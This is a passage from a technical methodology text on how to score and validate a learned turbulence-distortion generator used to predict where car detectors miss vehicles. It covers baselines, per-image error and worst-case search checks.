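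Predictions about conditions, images and detectors each need their own score. For conditions, the tester compares the predicted and observed miss rates at each level of Cn², averaged over all photographs. For images, the score is the average squared difference between each photograph's predicted and observed miss rates. For detectors, it is the share of the 45 possible pairs that have the same order in the predicted and observed rankings.

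The test should compare the learned generator with a phase-to-space simulator and a simple blur-and-warp program on the same photographs. The most important comparison is with an even simpler baseline, which predicts misses from the size of the car and the detector's confidence on the clean photograph. Small, faint cars are hard to find under almost any distortion, so even a bad generator will pick out some of the right images. Unless the generator beats this baseline at the held-out sites, the failures on its images add nothing to what the firm can already learn from the clean photographs. A generator might match the average miss rate and still predict misses on individual images less accurately than the baseline. The firm could then use it to estimate how often the camera will fail, but not to predict which cars the camera will miss.

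Worst-case images need a different check, because nobody can recreate in real air the exact pattern that a search has found. The tester can rank photographs by how far the search must move before the detector misses the car, the measure suggested earlier for turbulence searches. If the search finds realistic weaknesses, the photographs that need the smallest move should have the highest miss rates in real air. The tester can publish this ranking before filming too.
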